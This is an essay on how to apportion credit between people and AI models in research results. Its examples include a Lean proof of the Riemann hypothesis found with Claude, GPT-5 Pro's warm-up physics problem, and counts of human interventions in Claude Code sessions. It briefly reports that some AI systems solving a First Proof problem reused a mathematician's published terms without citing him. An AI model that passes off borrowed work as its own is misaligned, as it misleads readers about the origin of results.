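In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof, which consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's model Claude. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Their checks established the result but not who deserves credit for it, because Lean accepts a valid step whoever thought of it.

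The main evidence about credit is Alpöge's own statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Its timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. The interaction card below summarizes the account.

| Step | Who did it, according to Alpöge |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge |
| An earlier argument that gave a starting point | OpenAI, in a result released on 6 October |
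| Seeing that the argument was relevant | Alpöge |
| Deciding to combine two ideas from a simpler setting | Alpöge |
| Finding the corresponding situation for the real problem | Alpöge guided, working with Claude |
| Making the method work there, including a surprising choice at a key step | Mostly Claude |
| Writing the proof in Lean | Both |

On Feng and colleagues' scale, this is a landmark breakthrough by human-AI collaboration. According to the card, the person mostly chose the direction and the model did most of the later technical work. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admits he has little mastery of one of the fields the proof depends on, so he could hardly have dictated the parts that use it.

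The card can be no more accurate than the account it is based on, which Alpöge wrote from memory soon afterwards. Claude helped by searching the records and drafting the timeline, and Alpöge says he was paraphrasing Claude's summary on the parts where Claude was the expert. Because he released the Lean code and the statement but no transcript, a reader can't tell how many directions he tried and dropped, how often he rejected Claude's suggestions, or whether some of the ideas credited to him first appeared in Claude's replies.

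In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI couldn't have found it alone. The statement supports the first claim, since Alpöge guided the work and knew the subject well. It doesn't show that Claude would have failed without him, because nobody has reported a comparable attempt with no human direction. For the same reason, it doesn't support crediting the AI alone.

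Anthropic could still run a version of the missing experiment. It could take a model trained before the proof appeared, cut off its internet access, and give it the hypothesis alone, then add OpenAI's earlier argument, then the idea of combining the two methods, and finally the situation that Alpöge found. Lean could check the results without an expert. If the model succeeded only at the last stage, that would be good evidence that Alpöge's guidance was decisive for that model. Each run might be expensive, though, and a few failures wouldn't rule out success with more attempts or a better scaffold.

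### Warm-up problems and earlier papers

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of cases from computer science, physics and economics, says that its successes "were not achieved autonomously". People refined and checked the model's answers. Two better-known cases from 2025 show how a single piece of help can matter.

OpenAI's collection *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes a test by the physicist Alex Lupsasca, who had recently worked out the hidden symmetries of an equation from black hole physics. He asked GPT-5 Pro directly to find them, and it failed. He then gave it the same problem in flat space, with no black hole, as a warm-up. GPT-5 Pro solved the warm-up and then solved the original problem.

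The warm-up was a task-specific hint from somebody who knew the answer, although it didn't contain the answer. It directed the model to a particular simpler problem and suggested that there was something to find. The success shows that the model could make the later step after that preparation. To find out whether it needed Lupsasca's choice of warm-up, an evaluator could give it only a general instruction to choose and solve a simpler version first. The evaluator should also repeat the direct question, since one failure may be bad luck.

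The other case involves Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had concluded, but not published, that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by picking up tails from different viruses. The co-scientist proposed the same explanation within days, and popular accounts contrasted this with the years the team had spent.

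Google's *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025) reports that the researchers gave the system a page of background and two papers. One was the team's own 2023 paper, whose title already stated that these pieces of DNA steal the tails of viruses. The system still had to propose that the tails could come from a wider range of viruses, which is a much smaller step than the popular accounts implied. Running the system with and without the 2023 paper would show how much the paper helped.

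A model can also find a paper that helps it by itself. Richard Schwartz contributed the √3 problem in First Proof's second batch, and he had already published a solution to a closely related problem. In a statement he wrote before the test, he estimated that a good graduate student who knew that solution could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while somebody who didn't might need years. Three AI systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Some reused his terms and labels without citing him.

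*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2026 proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, also relied on human work. The machine assembled the strategy, but it started from a human research programme and a public repository of earlier work. The essay discusses a much stricter test, in which a prover gets no outside data or theory. Language models can't take this test because they learn from human writing.

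Human mathematicians build on earlier papers too, and anyone using the model will normally have the same papers. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do for such a user should let the model use them, but testing whether it can produce the central idea requires checking whether that idea was already published.

### Counting interventions

Complete transcripts of agents in everyday use may be private or too long to read, so companies count how often people step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives these counts for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

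That is reasonable evidence that the agent needed less help. But the staff also had months to learn to write better instructions, and the count doesn't separate their improvement from the model's. Among the public, experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, but they also more often let it act without approving each step. They had apparently switched to watching it work and stepping in when something went wrong, so they interrupted the agent more even though they gave it more freedom.

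The count also leaves out help that the agent asks for. About a third of the times Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches. An expert who answers "the second one" hasn't interrupted the agent, but that choice may determine whether the project succeeds.

People can also help before the agent starts. *The Agentic Researcher* describes researchers who begin by telling the agent their intuitions, which strategies have failed and which directions look promising. It warns that an agent may follow an unproductive path for too long if the plan lacks detail. A person who has steered the agent with a thorough plan may therefore intervene less later.

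Suppose one user asks an agent to find the payroll fault and approves 40 actions, each with the word "yes". Another mentions in the opening instructions that the clocks went back that night, and sends nothing else. The first user is counted as intervening 40 times and the second as never intervening, even though the second supplied most of the answer.
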